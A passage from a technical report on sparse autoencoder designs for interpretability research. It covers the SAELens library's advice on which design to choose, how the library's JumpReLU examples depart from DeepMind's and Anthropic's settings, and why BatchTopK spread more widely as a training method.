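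The guide also advises users on which designs to choose:

| Design | Main sparsity settings | The guide's advice |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Penalty weight | Outdated, but easy to train |
| Gated | Penalty weight | Outdated |
| TopK | Number of active latents per token | Outdated for most purposes |
| BatchTopK | Average number of active latents | Among the best, and easy to train |
| JumpReLU with DeepMind's penalty | Penalty weight, window, starting threshold | Among the best, but needs more tuning and ideally at least 2 billion tokens |
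| JumpReLU with Anthropic's penalty | The same, plus the steepness of tanh and the pre-act loss | Somewhat easier to train, but has more settings |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | Average number of active latents, nested dictionary sizes | Best on many measures, but slower and harder to set up |

The seventh design, Matching Pursuit, is mainly for research on SAEs themselves. The library implements Anthropic's and DeepMind's versions of JumpReLU as two values of one setting, and it classes the rule OpenAI used in 2025 as outdated.

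A lab's method can change when it becomes a library option. The SAELens example with DeepMind's penalty uses a window about a third as wide as DeepMind's, relative to the scale of the activations. The example sets the window to 0.01 and scales activations with 1,024 entries to an average length of about 32. DeepMind sets it to 0.001 and scales activations to an average length of about 1, which is equivalent to a window of about 0.032 on the library's scale. Lieberum and colleagues warn that a window that is too narrow can stop thresholds from training and leave the SAE with too many active latents. The SAELens guide tells users to widen the window if L0 doesn't fall, but some of the trouble people have with DeepMind's method may come from settings that DeepMind did not use.

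The example for Anthropic's version probably contains a similar mistake. It sets the starting threshold to 0.1, but in Anthropic's recipe 0.1 is the logarithm of the starting threshold, so the threshold itself starts at about 1.1. A researcher who reports using either lab's JumpReLU may therefore have trained something slightly different.

Researchers also combine parts that no lab used together. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which examines a model that generates molecules, trains SAEs with BatchTopK, fixed decoder lengths and a form of Anthropic's resampling. It resets latents that have stopped firing, up to 2% of the total at a time, every ten passes through the data from the twentieth onwards. This resampling serves the same purpose as AuxK in the original BatchTopK design.

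Researchers sometimes reuse a design choice along with its original explanation, even when that explanation no longer applies. *Llama Scope* (2024) fixes the decoder lengths of its TopK SAEs and gives the scaling loophole as the reason, although TopK has no penalty that the loophole could lower. Fixing the lengths may still help TopK choose the right latents, but that is not the reason the paper gives.

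Many researchers download SAEs instead of training their own, so they get whichever activation function those SAEs were trained with. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces SAEs with the 2023 ReLU encoder but then uses the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which have a JumpReLU activation.

BatchTopK spread as a training method, while DeepMind's JumpReLU spread mostly as finished SAEs, partly because BatchTopK was easier to adopt. A researcher could choose the average L0 directly and expect a usable result from a smaller training budget. BatchTopK didn't have an early lead, since both methods became public in July 2024. JumpReLU also had a large lab behind it and more than 400 trained SAEs a month later.

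Habit may now reinforce this advantage, as in Arthur's model, because each new BatchTopK study adds code and results for others to build on. But the field doesn't seem locked in. The guide says JumpReLU may be the better design, and users can try it by changing only a few settings. Switching back is just as easy, because SAELens saves every finished BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE.
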